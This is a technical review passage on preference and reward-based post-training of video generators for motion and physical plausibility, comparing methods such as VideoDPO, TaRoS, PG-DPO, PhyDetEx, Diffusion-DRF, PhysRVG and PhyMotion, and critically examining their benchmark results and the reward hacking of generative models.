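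Liu and colleagues also warn that people can see a marked drop in video quality while VideoReward's scores stay high, though they give no figures. They attribute this to the reward model being differentiable, which makes it easy to manipulate. This explanation best fits methods that follow the reward's gradient. DPO and GRPO don't use that gradient, but they can still exploit a flawed score by repeatedly favouring the videos it overrates.

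### Why nearly still videos score well

Hands are less likely to distort, and objects less likely to vanish, in a clip with little movement. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *McSc*, found a strong negative correlation between motion and visual quality scores. The stiller clip in a pair will therefore often get the higher overall score, just as annotators often prefer it, and DPO on such pairs then biases the generator towards static video.

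The "dynamic degree" metric in VBench reveals this static bias by using optical flow to estimate the share of a generator's clips that contain substantial movement. Yang and colleagues measured the dynamic degree of VideoCrafter2, an older open generator, after several kinds of training.

| Training | Dynamic degree | Motion smoothness | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 42.50 | 97.73 | 80.44 |
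| SFT | 40.06 | 96.15 | 78.47 |
| VideoDPO | 32.64 | 92.18 | 81.93 |
| McSc, object motion only | 40.57 | 96.07 | 83.15 |
| McSc, camera motion only | 38.65 | 95.33 | 82.81 |
| McSc, both | 43.26 | 97.88 | 83.97 |

VideoDPO builds its preference pairs with an automatic score for visual quality and text alignment. Training on these pairs reduced dynamic degree, VBench's measure of motion, by nearly a quarter, but the VBench total still rose by 1.5 points, so a developer who looked only at the total would have missed the loss of motion.

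McSc tries to preserve motion by changing how much each video in a pair counts:

$$w_w = 0.5 + \sigma(m_w - m_l), \qquad w_l = 2 - w_w$$

Here $m_w$ and $m_l$ are the motion scores of the preferred and rejected videos, each the sum of a score for object motion and one for camera motion. If the two scores are equal, both videos have a weight of 1. If the preferred video scores 2 points lower, its weight falls to 0.62 and the rejected video's weight rises to 1.38. Training then pulls the generator less strongly towards the preferred video, as intended. But it also pushes the generator harder away from the rejected video, which seems to work against the goal because that video has more motion.

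The full method scored only 0.76 points above its base model on dynamic degree, so it preserved motion but added little. With only one of the two corrections, it scored below the base model. McSc also uses a different reward model from VideoDPO, so the weights may not explain the whole difference between their results. Yang and colleagues tested a second generator, the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan 2.1, but their comparison includes only its VBench total, quality and semantic scores, not dynamic degree.

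Better preference pairs can address the bias more directly. Zhu and colleagues added slow-motion clips as negatives, and Wu, Kag and colleagues matched the motion within each pair. *TeleBoost* uses DPO to suppress static frames and lifeless "zombie" motion, which SFT can't easily penalise because it trains only on good examples. DPO can therefore increase or reduce movement, depending on which clips are preferred.

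### When several rewards compete

Rewarding motion can cause the opposite fault. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a generator can raise a motion score through rapid flicker or camera shake, and a text-alignment score by matching superficial cues. For example, a video with a large, obvious desk lamp might score well even if nobody turns the key. Developers usually add such rewards together with fixed weights, so the generator can raise the easiest one first and neglect the others.

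Image generators show a similar pattern. The survey by Liu, He and Li describes a study in which training on aesthetic rewards led to oversaturated colours and extreme contrast. Training on rewards for matching the prompt led to deformed objects, including lettering distorted in ways that raised a text-recognition score.

For video, Li, Liang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 with DanceGRPO, an ordinary form of GRPO, using VideoAlign as the reward. The VBench score for showing the right kinds of object rose from 74.8 to 77.7, but the score for spatial relationships fell from 68.1 to 62.9. The total barely changed, from 79.58 to 79.46. In another test with three rewards, text alignment rose from −1.91 to −1.17 while visual quality fell from 3.45 to 3.41. This drop in visual quality is very small, so the drop in spatial relationships is better evidence of the problem.

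GRPO can also magnify noise when a reward saturates, meaning that all the videos in a group score nearly alike. It divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is then small, so score differences that may be noise become larger. In training runs by Li, Liang and colleagues, rewards under DanceGRPO repeatedly rose and collapsed.

Their method, TaRoS, gives less weight to saturated rewards. It measures how unevenly a reward is spread over a group of $G$ videos:

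$$S(\mathbf{r}) = \frac{\sqrt{G} - \lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert_1 / \lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert_2}{\sqrt{G} - 1}$$

The vector $\mathbf{r}$ holds the group's scores, $\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert_1$ is their sum if none is negative, and $\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If all the clips in a group of 16 score 0.8, $S$ is 0. If four score 0.8 and the rest score 0, $S$ is 0.67. $S$ is much less sensitive to differences between clips when they all score fairly high. If half score 0.9 and half score 0.7, $S$ is only 0.01.

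TaRoS puts the rewards in a fixed order, starting with visual quality. A reward gains weight if its group average is high relative to a threshold, and if its scores are spread more unevenly than the next reward's. The weights add up to 1 and change from group to group.

With a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model as the judge, TaRoS raised Wan's VBench total from 79.58 to 80.56, while DanceGRPO with the same judge reached 79.72. On the 14-billion-parameter Wan, TaRoS raised the total from 81.46 to 82.09, but aesthetic quality fell from 65.3 to 60.7. In a human study, 65 raters preferred TaRoS to the original Wan in 48% to 53% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, and the original in 17% to 19%. The raters saw no DanceGRPO videos, so the study can't show how much the changing weights contributed. Li, Liang and colleagues themselves say that TaRoS reduces reward hacking but doesn't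 eliminate it.

### How DPO can make preferred videos less likely

DPO can widen the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected videos while lowering both. *Beyond Reward Margin* (Xu, Kai and colleagues, 2025) reports that both probabilities fell as VideoCrafter2 was trained with VideoDPO. The lost probability has to go to other videos, which the preference data doesn't cover.

To explain the fall, Xu and colleagues work out how one training step on a pair changes the probability of any video $o$. In simplified form,

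$$\Delta \log p(o) \;\propto\; (1-a)\; G_o \cdot \left(K_{o,w}\,G_w - K_{o,l}\,G_l\right)$$

Each $G$ is the change in the generator's prediction that would make that video more likely. Each $K$ measures how much training on one video carries over to another. The number $a$ grows as the generator separates the pair more clearly.

Now let $o$ be the preferred video. If the two clips are almost the same, the terms in brackets are almost the same too. The push away from the rejected clip then cancels much of the pull towards the preferred one, and can outweigh it. DPO also pushes hardest on pairs that the generator doesn't yet separate well, because $1-a$ is largest for them. For well-separated pairs, $1-a$ approaches 0 and the preferred video's likelihood stops rising. Xu and colleagues treat this as a second form of the problem, although the likelihood doesn't fall in this case.

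This is a problem for the matched pairs that reduce static bias. Wu, Kag and colleagues note that many pixels in their paired clips are identical, and that in studies of language models, DPO lowered the likelihood of preferred answers when the two answers differed by only a few edits. This may be another reason their matched pairs needed labels on short segments to work well. For images, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Diffusion-SDPO* that standard DPO can raise the generator's error on both the preferred and the rejected picture.

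Xu and colleagues' remedy, PG-DPO, pushes the model away from the rejected video less strongly when that video is hard to distinguish from the preferred one. Once a pair is well separated, PG-DPO switches to making the preferred video more likely relative to the reference model. They tested it on image-to-video generation with the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1, using 3,000 training pairs. In 81.7% of training steps, PG-DPO raised the preferred video's probability more than VideoDPO did.

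VideoAlign chose the best and worst of four clips for each training pair and also scored the trained generator, so the gains in its scores partly reflect the choice of judge. The generator's VideoAlign motion score rose from 0.83 to 1.02, while VideoDPO reached 0.86. Its text-alignment score rose from 0.46 to 0.63, while VideoDPO reached 0.48. A separate aesthetic score rose only from 0.673 to 0.699.

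*Reg-DPO* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses the simpler safeguard that Liu and colleagues had suggested, adding supervised fine-tuning to the DPO objective. This keeps training the generator to be accurate on good videos even when the gap is already wide.

### Stronger penalties and smaller updates

A stronger penalty limits improvement as well as reward hacking. The form of the penalty also mattered in Liu and colleagues' video experiments. A constant penalty gave better text alignment than a varying one at every strength (β) they tried, so adjusting β did not make up for the varying schedule.

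In their survey, Liu, He and Li describe two more selective penalties. GARDO penalises only samples on which the reward model is uncertain, and gradually updates the reference model so that the generator can keep improving. DDRL penalises the generator for assigning low probability to real data, which should stop it from forgetting common patterns. DDRL's test was larger, with over a million GPU hours of experiments and 10,000 human evaluations, but few developers could afford a test on that scale. Liu, He and Li don't specify whether either method was tested on images or video.

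GRPO's limit on updates can also fail. GRPO-Guard, a paper also covered in the survey, found that the ratio of a sample's new probability to its old one drifts below 1 on average. If the average is 0.9 and the upper limit is 1.2, a sample's ratio can rise a third above the average before the limit takes effect. GRPO-Guard divides each ratio by the average, which brings the average back to 1.

Liu and colleagues used low-rank updates (LoRA) to limit the damage from Flow-DPO. These updates take little compute, but they also restrict how much the generator can learn, and the team reports no measured comparison with full training. LoRA didn't prevent reward hacking either, since text alignment fell to 28.1% in one of their alignment experiments, all of which used LoRA.

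### Larger reward models

In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger reward model is harder to exploit. Their reward model compares two outputs for the same prompt, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether one is better than the other. They trained versions with 1 to 26 billion parameters and used them to train two image generators, Seedream 3.0 and FLUX.1-dev, and the video generator Seedance 1.0.

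| Reward model | Seedream, images | FLUX, images | Seedance, video from text | Seedance, video from an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 67.0 | – | – |
| 1 billion | 74.9 | 70.7 | +28% | +29% |
| 8 billion | 81.6 | 73.0 | +45% | +41% |
| 26 billion | 84.8 | 73.6 | +49% | +47% |

The image scores, out of 100, measure how well people judged the pictures to match their prompts. The video figures are the share of comparisons that the trained generator won against the version with only supervised fine-tuning, minus the share it lost. They also measure only how well the clips matched their prompts. Wu, Gao and colleagues leave motion to future work, so the results don't show whether a larger reward model prevents static bias.

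The claim to have solved reward hacking rests mainly on the spread of the rewards. With the smaller reward models, the scores converged early in training, which suggests that the generator had settled on a narrow range of high-scoring outputs. With the 26-billion-parameter model, the scores stayed spread out. But a reward model could give outputs different scores and still rank them wrongly. The human ratings are stronger evidence, because they show that prompt adherence kept improving.

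Li, Liang and colleagues got a less favourable result on video, where a larger judge delayed saturation but the rewards still levelled off with longer training. They also scored 2,000 real videos, grouped by subject, to look for bias towards certain content. VideoAlign's scores had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of up to 55.8%, against 3.4% for the 72-billion-parameter judge. A generator could therefore raise its VideoAlign score by drifting towards subjects that score highly. However, low variation doesn't prove that a judge is accurate, since a judge that gave every clip the same score would have none.

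Larger reward models also need more compute, because they have to score outputs throughout training. One with 26 billion parameters is about three times as large as HunyuanVideo 1.5. *RewardDance* also needs a good reference output for each prompt. In the image experiments, references chosen from the best of 16 candidates gave a score of 83.6, and references chosen from the worst gave 80.6.

### Rewards that account for uncertainty or keep changing

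Liu and colleagues recommend reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, as GARDO does. Their survey reports that GARDO makes training more stable and reduces exploitation of the reward model's blind spots, but gives no figures. The reward model must provide a reliable uncertainty estimate, which adds computation, and penalising uncertain samples may also discourage good but unusual videos. The penalty also can't catch errors missing from the reward model's input, such as a ball that vanishes between two sampled frames, because they can't raise its uncertainty estimate.

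Other methods change the reward during training, as *CoRe* does. Self-Paced GRPO, which Li, Gu and colleagues describe in their survey of post-training, first emphasises visual quality, then shifts towards temporal coherence and text alignment as the generator improves. *SHIFT* (2026) alternates between training the generator and retraining reward models that distinguish real motion from generated motion. The retraining adds work to every run and can correct only the weaknesses that appear in the new examples.

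## Can real videos, simulators and physical measurements replace human labels?

Real videos, simulators and physical measurements can replace some human labels. Several teams have trained generators without collecting new human preferences, using real footage, a vision-language model or measured motion to choose the better clips. Measured motion gives the most precise signal, but only for a few kinds of event, such as a rolling ball or a walking person. Vision-language models can score almost any clip, but their physics scores agree only weakly with people's. Other methods leave the generator unchanged and improve each clip during sampling.

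### Real footage as the winner

Ordinary real-world footage obeys physics, so a developer can use it as the preferred video in a preference pair without asking an annotator. In Reg-DPO, Du and colleagues collect real clips, discard static scenes and clips with frequent cuts or heavy effects, and convert the rest to one format. The generator then makes its own version of each clip from a reference frame and a caption, which serves as the rejected video.

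They also found that professional annotators needed about 20 seconds for each five-second video and about 10 days for 9,788 pairs. Only 10.9% of the data had a clear winner that was also good in its own right, whereas pairs with a real clip usually have one.

Real and generated clips can be too easy to tell apart, though. DPO's loss falls quickly on such pairs, and Du and colleagues saw training collapse into grid-like blur, so they added supervised fine-tuning to the loss. By default, the pull towards the real clip has twice the weight of the push away from the generated one. They trained the 14-billion-parameter image-to-video version of Wan 2.1 and report better results than existing methods in human ratings and on VBench. But the raters judged video quality and prompt following, and the VBench measures covered consistency, motion and picture quality, so these results don't show whether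 the physics improved.

*RDPO* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the winner and loser more alike. To produce the winner, it adds noise to a real clip and has the generator remove it, as in DenseDPO, so the result tends to follow the real motion in the generator's own style. The loser starts from pure noise. To reduce the difference in style further, RDPO draws several noisy versions of the real clip and keeps the one closest to the generator's own partly denoised latent. Training starts with heavily noised clips, which teach overall motion, and moves on to lightly noised ones, which preserve finer interactions.

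The team tested this on LTX-Video-2B, with 8,000 pairs per training stage from a public collection of physical phenomena. They used the Physics-IQ benchmark, in which a generator continues a real scene, and which compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real continuations.

| Training | Physics-IQ |
|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 24.40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on real clips | 24.63 |
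| Preference pairs only | 24.71 |
| Both | 25.21 |

The preference pairs alone did barely better than imitation, and even the combination gained less than a point. Qian and colleagues also had experts label 1,000 pairs, which took about ten times as long as making 8,000 automatic ones. The automatic pairs led to a higher Physics-IQ score than the expert-labeled pairs, and a mixture of the two did best on most measures. Because there were eight times as many automatic pairs, their higher score doesn't show that each one is as useful as an expert-labeled pair.

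*Hierarchical Fine-grained Preference Optimization for Physically Plausible Video Generation* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents PhysHPO, a method that automatically selects suitable real clips from existing datasets and applies preferences at four levels: the whole clip, its first and last frames, the paths of motion, and the match between the story and the picture. *Physically Plausible Video Generation via Visual-Semantic Chain-of-Events Conditioning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists PhysHPO's results on PhyGenBench, a set of 160 prompts about 27 physical laws. PhysHPO raised the average score of the 5-billion-parameter CogVideoX from 45 to 61, with the largest gain on materials (42 to 65) and the smallest on heat (40 to 50). Because PhysHPO changes both the data and the form of the preferences, these scores don't show how much the real footage contributed.

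### Learning the look of real footage

Real clips differ from generated ones in grain, sharpness, lighting and camera shake as well as in physics. Suppose a real clip of a desk lamp turning on is labeled better than a generated clip in which the lamp stays dark. The label is correct, but grain distinguishes the two clips just as well as the lamp's light does. A generator could therefore lower its loss by copying the grain while still leaving the lamp dark.

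This shortcut is easy to learn. The evaluator in *PHYPROBE*, for example, was far more accurate when comparing a real video with a generated one than when comparing two generated videos.

In *PhyDetEx*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2025) found a similar association in vision-language models. They asked InternVL2.5-26B whether the motion in a set of videos was realistic, then asked again after telling it that the videos were AI-generated. Its accuracy on physically impossible videos rose from 65% to 90%, but on real videos it fell from 78% to 52%. The videos were the same both times, so being told they were AI-generated made the model more likely to judge their motion unrealistic.

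Chen, Deng and colleagues deliberately use the difference between real and generated images for training. In the first of two stages, their image generator learns to assign higher likelihood to professional photographs than to its own output. In the second, software finds the most eye-catching part of a photograph and has an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, redraw that part. Training then treats the original photograph as preferred to the redrawn copy. With only 512 pairs, two versions of Stable Diffusion did about as well on automatic measures as with conventional preference training.

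Learning the look of real photographs is useful for an image generator, but learning the look of real footage doesn't teach a video generator why a lamp lights. The damaged copies suggest using video pairs that share the same scene and differ only in the event. RDPO partly achieves this because the generator renders both clips. Its protection against learning only the look of real footage probably weakens in the later stages, where less noise leaves more of the real texture in the winning clip.

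Real footage also shows only one correct outcome. It can't show which part of a generated clip was wrong, and it provides no example when a user asks for a cartoon or a dream.

### Vision-language models as critics

A vision-language model can compare two generated clips, so the preferences don't reflect differences between real and generated footage. In an early example, *Improving Dynamic Object Interactions in Text-to-Video Generation with AI Feedback* (2024), Furuta and colleagues trained a generator with DPO on preferences from Gemini, according to *Diffusion-DRF* (2026).

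In *PhysCorr*, Wang, Wang and Li (2025) built a small reward model for physics with two parts. One measures how similar each frame's features are to the next frame's. The other scores a model's answers to an easier and a harder question about the mechanics of the scene. The score is 0 if the easier answer is wrong, 0.5 if only the easier answer is right, and 1 if both are right. The answering model has 0.5 billion parameters and was trained to imitate one with 7 billion.

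PhysCorr still depends on human labels, because its reward model learned from human plausibility scores for 3,000 videos. The trained model then scores several clips for each of 108 prompts and pairs the best with the worst, without further human labels. DPO gives extra weight to pairs with unusual scores. PhysCorr says this emphasises pairs with a large difference in physics, but the weight depends only on how rare the two scores are.

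A frozen clip gets the highest possible frame-similarity score, and a small ball can vanish with little change to the features of the whole frame. After training, the amount of motion fell slightly in VideoCrafter2 and rose slightly in Wan 2.1, so the reward didn't cause a large loss of movement here. VBench's quality score rose by less than 0.3 points for both generators. The paper also reports better physical realism, but these VBench figures don't measure it.

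#### Teaching the critic first

Wang, Wang and Zhang trained their critic to recognise physical errors before using it to label pairs. A language model rewrote each real video's caption to describe something impossible, and HunyuanVideo generated clips from the new captions. A large vision-language model then discarded clips that didn't show the intended error. This left 2,588 pairs, which the team used to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL.

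In this training set, every plausible video is real and every implausible one is generated, so the critic could have learned the same shortcut. The test set can reveal this because 102 of its 250 plausible videos are generated. A critic that rejected all generated videos would be right on only 59% of the plausible ones. PhyDetEx was right on 89.2%, so it must have accepted at least 75 of the 102 generated ones. It also caught 75.6% of the implausible videos, up from 57.2% before fine-tuning.

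The 1.3-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 generated 12 videos for each prompt. From each set, PhyDetEx selected the video it most confidently classified as plausible and the one it most confidently classified as implausible. The table shows the effect of training Wan 2.1 with DPO on 2,500 such pairs, measured with VideoPhy's automatic rater.

| Critic that chose the pairs | Physics | Prompt adherence |
|---|---|---|
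| None (original generator) | 36.16 | 42.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL before fine-tuning | 35.92 | 42.69 |
| PhyDetEx | 37.63 | 43.81 |

The comparison with the untrained critic is useful because only the source of the preferences changed. The physics score fell slightly when the preferences came from the untrained critic and rose by about 1.5 points when they came from the specialised one. In one example, a tyre that had spun in place now rolls down the slope.

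If PhyDetEx finds none of the 12 videos plausible, the least implausible one becomes the winner despite its errors. PhyDetEx also tends to favour simple scenes. It rated Wan 2.1's small version as highly as the much larger Wan 2.2, which the team attributes to the simpler actions in the small model's videos. A generator trained on these preferences could therefore score higher by producing simpler actions. PhyDetEx also misses some deformations and violations of gravity.

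#### Sending the gradient through a frozen critic

*Diffusion-DRF* needs neither preference pairs nor a trained reward model. It starts from 5,077 real clips with captions. A language model turns each caption into questions about prompt adherence, physics and visual quality, and a vision-language model supplies the target answers, each a "yes" with a short explanation. The generator makes its own clip from the caption, and training lowers

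$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p\left(a_k \mid \text{video},\, q,\, a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}\right)$$

Here $q$ is a question, $a_1$ is the word "yes", and $a_2$ to $a_K$ are the tokens of the explanation. The loss is low if the generated clip makes the target answer likely. The critic, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, stays frozen, and the gradient passes back through it and the decoder to the last four of 25 denoising steps. For questions about physics and visual quality, the critic also receives frames from the real clip.

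The overall VBench-2.0 score of the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 rose from 52.99 to 55.38, with a standard deviation of 0.26 across three training runs. Fine-tuning directly on the same real clips raised the score to only 53.42. The physics score rose much more than the overall score, but the experiments with fewer questions make that result harder to interpret.

| Feedback | Overall | Physics | Creativity |
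|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 52.99 | 48.40 | 53.79 |
| Prompt adherence only | 52.15 | 55.64 | 49.41 |
| Visual quality only | 52.45 | 51.28 | 50.53 |
| Physics only | 51.81 | 56.28 | 37.04 |
| All three, without real clips | 53.15 | 56.34 | 50.41 |
| All three, with matching real clips | 55.38 | 56.85 | 54.58 |

Questions about prompt adherence alone produced most of the physics gain, so the physics questions can't be the main cause. This may be because the benchmark's physics score covers changes of state in mechanics, heat and materials, so a generator that shows the requested change more often may score higher. The matching real clips added only half a point to physics, but they account for nearly all of the overall gain. Without them, or with clips from unrelated captions, the overall score was within normal variation of the original.

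The physics gain also depended on the generator. On CogVideoX, the method raised the physics score only from 52.18 to 52.69, although it raised the overall score by 2.37 points.

Sixteen people compared the trained Wan with the original on 200 prompts. They preferred the trained version in 29% of comparisons and the original in 17%, and called the rest ties. They judged only whether the clip showed what the prompt described, so the evidence for better physics comes from automatic scores. The team also tested checkpoints throughout training and reported the best one for each method, which tends to make all the scores slightly too high.

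The content of the explanations mattered, not just their length. When the team swapped them between videos, so that each question had a fluent but irrelevant explanation, the overall score fell to 52.47. The gradient was also somewhat concentrated on visible faults. In a test with artificial blur, noise and frozen frames, the faults filled about 10% of the clip and received 25% of the gradient. The other 75% went elsewhere, even though these faults are easier to see than a wrong bounce.

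The critic sees only ten of the clip's 49 frames, so it can miss brief errors. Training also collapses after about 3,000 steps.

### Measuring the path of an object

Software can measure motion directly if it knows which object to follow and where that object should go. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PhysRVG*, do this for collisions, pendulums, free fall and rolling. The generator receives the first five frames of a real video and produces the rest. A person marks the centre of each relevant object in the first frame, and a tracking model follows it through both the real and the generated clip. The average distance between the two paths is

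$$O = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\left\lVert p_{t,s}-\hat{p}_{t,s}\right\rVert$$

where $p_{t,s}$ is the real position of object $s$ in frame $t$, $\hat{p}_{t,s}$ is its position in the generated clip, $N$ is the number of objects and $T$ the number of generated frames. The reward for GRPO is $-O$, so a smaller distance earns more.

At first, every frame had the same weight $w_t$, and the generator learned to produce simple straight motion and avoid collisions. A ball that goes straight through a wall still matches the real path until impact, so its average error can stay small. Even a reward based on measurement can lead to reward hacking if the measurement is an average, so the team gave more weight to the frames around each collision. The software finds collisions from sudden changes in acceleration.

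GRPO also worked poorly on difficult scenes, because every clip in a group could be bad. If the group's average error exceeds a threshold, the method adds the ordinary velocity loss on the real clip, so the generator has a correct example to imitate until its own clips are good enough to compare.

On the team's own benchmark, PhysRVG's average error was 15.0, compared with 113.4 for Magi-1 and 103.2 for Kling 2.5. The benchmark uses the same measure as the reward, which favours PhysRVG. Kling also started from only a still image, which doesn't show how fast a ball is moving. Magi-1 is the fairer comparison because it continues a video. The gap was much smaller on the separate VideoPhy-2 test, where the physics scores were 0.44 for PhysRVG, 0.41 for Kling and 0.38 for Magi-1.

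The reward uses only the centre of each object. A ball that slides down a slope without turning gets the same reward as one that rolls, if its centre follows the same path. Liquids, melting and light have no single centre to follow. The method also needs a real continuation for each training clip, and a text prompt alone doesn't determine one. For example, two clips of a phone falling into a pool can both be right even if the phones follow different paths.

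### Checking a body in a simulator

*PhyMotion* (2026) needs no matching real video because it checks a person's movement against the limits of the human body. Software recovers the 3D pose in each frame and transfers the motion to a humanoid in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The simulator calculates the forces the motion would require. The reward is the average of three scores.

| Score | What lowers it |
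|---|---|
| Joints and body | Joints that turn too fast or too far, body parts that pass through each other |
| Contact | Feet that slide, float or sink into the floor, loss of balance |
| Forces | Unrealistic joint torques, ground forces or effort |

Six annotators compared 1,200 pairs of videos on body structure, balance and naturalness. Excluding ties, PhyMotion's scores matched their choices about 80% of the time, while most existing measures matched them 50% to 66% of the time. Its rank correlation with their judgments was 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the best existing measure. PhyMotion is clearly better than general-purpose judges, although people also consider things its scores don't cover.

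The team then used the reward to train Causal Forcing, a fast generator based on the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan. Its Elo rating, calculated from people's pairwise choices, rose from 1,553 to 1,621, which means the trained version should win about 60% of comparisons with the version before this training. It also rated slightly higher than the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.2, which scored 1,604. These human judgments are stronger evidence than a gain on the reward itself.

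However, the share of clips with substantial movement fell by 35%, and by 55% for another generator, FastWan. A person who stands still places little strain on the joints and rarely slides or floats, so the reward favours stillness. The balance rule may add to the problem because it penalises frames in which the body's centre of mass isn't above the area between the supporting feet, which also happens in ordinary running.

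The loss of movement isn't entirely bad, because jittery limbs also count as motion. Gemini rated 21.5% of clips as showing the full requested action after training, up from 13.9%. People found the pace appropriate in 88% of clips, about the same as before, but the share they considered too slow rose from 3% to 8%.

PhyMotion cannot score a falling phone, and it would give a physically perfect Macarena the same reward even if the prompt had asked for a different dance. Simulators and trackers give precise feedback because a developer has already chosen the objects and the rules. Each new kind of event, such as pouring or burning, needs another way to reconstruct the scene and another set of rules.

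### Help during generation

*Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) leaves the generator's parameters unchanged. Its method, WMReward, uses the video network V-JEPA 2 as a reward while searching among the clips the generator could produce.

A search like this can help only if the generator sometimes gets the event right. Wan2.2-T2V-A14B has a 17% pass rate on PhyRubric-Bench. If every prompt were equally hard, eight independent attempts would include at least one good clip 77% of the time (1 − 0.83⁸). The real figure is lower because some prompts almost always fail. The search also needs a reward that can identify the good clip. V-JEPA 2 captures only limited information about weight and friction, and its scores may be unreliable early in sampling, when the estimate of the finished clip is blurry.

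Wang, Hu and colleagues instead give the generator more detailed instructions. A language model divides the prompt into up to five events. For the desk lamp, these could be a hand reaching the key, the key turning, the lamp lighting and the desk brightening. The software looks up relevant physical formulas and estimates quantities for each event. It then makes a picture of the starting scene and edits it step by step, with separate tools for changes in colour, texture, position and shape.

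These pictures guide the generator during sampling. The software interpolates between their latents and adds the differences to the video's latent, more strongly as denoising proceeds. The prompt also changes, and classifier-free guidance steers the clip towards a description of the correct events and away from an impossible version, such as liquid flowing upwards from a tilted container.

The method raised PhyGenBench scores for all four generators in the test.

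| Generator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-5B | 45.0 | 72.5 |
| Wan2.1-1.3B-VACE | 53.0 | 63.3 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 40.0 | 70.8 |
| Wan2.2-14B | 54.0 | 72.1 |

PhyGenBench checks whether the important events appear and happen in the right order, which is what the added pictures and descriptions specify. Much of the gain may therefore come from following the prompt more completely. The gain on Physics-IQ was smaller, with Wan 2.2 improving from 38.3 to 44.9, but it is better evidence about motion because Physics-IQ compares movement with real footage.

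The formulas influence the video less than they seem to, because the language model converts their numbers into loose descriptions such as "pale" before they reach the prompt. Linear interpolation between two pictures also contains no information about acceleration, so the generator still has to determine how fast an object falls. Nothing checks the finished clip, so a mistake in the plan can end up in the video.

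### Comparing the gains

Comparisons are most informative within a single paper, where the generator, prompts and evaluator stay the same. The PhysHPO figures in this table come from Wang, Hu and colleagues.

| Method | Generator | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDPO | LTX-Video-2B | Physics-IQ | 24.40 | 25.21 |
| PhysHPO | CogVideoX-5B | PhyGenBench | 45 | 61 |
| PhyDetEx | Wan2.1-1.3B | VideoPhy, physics | 36.16 | 37.63 |
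| Diffusion-DRF | Wan2.1-1.3B | VBench-2.0, physics | 48.40 | 56.85 |
| PhyMotion | Causal Forcing 1.3B | Human Elo rating | 1,553 | 1,621 |
| Chain of events | Wan2.2-14B | Physics-IQ | 38.3 | 44.9 |

The methods can't be ranked by the size of their gains, because Physics-IQ points don't convert to PhyGenBench points or Elo at a fixed rate. Some generators also have more room for improvement than others. The chain-of-events method, for example, gained between 10 and 31 points on PhyGenBench, depending on the generator.

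Even on the same benchmark, papers can report different scores for the same model. *PhyMotion* reports a VBench-2.0 score of 45.6 for the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan 2.1, while *Diffusion-DRF* reports 52.99. The 7.4-point difference is about three times the overall gain that *Diffusion-DRF* reports. Resolution, clip length and sampling steps can all affect the score, so subtracting one paper's baseline from another's result would be meaningless.

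Automatic evaluators also add errors. Li, Gu and colleagues warn that reliable supervision for motion over time is scarce, so researchers rely on substitute measures and learned evaluators that can be biased. In the MoAlign experiments, for example, a frozen clip earned a high physics score. The same bias may also affect some of the gains in the table.
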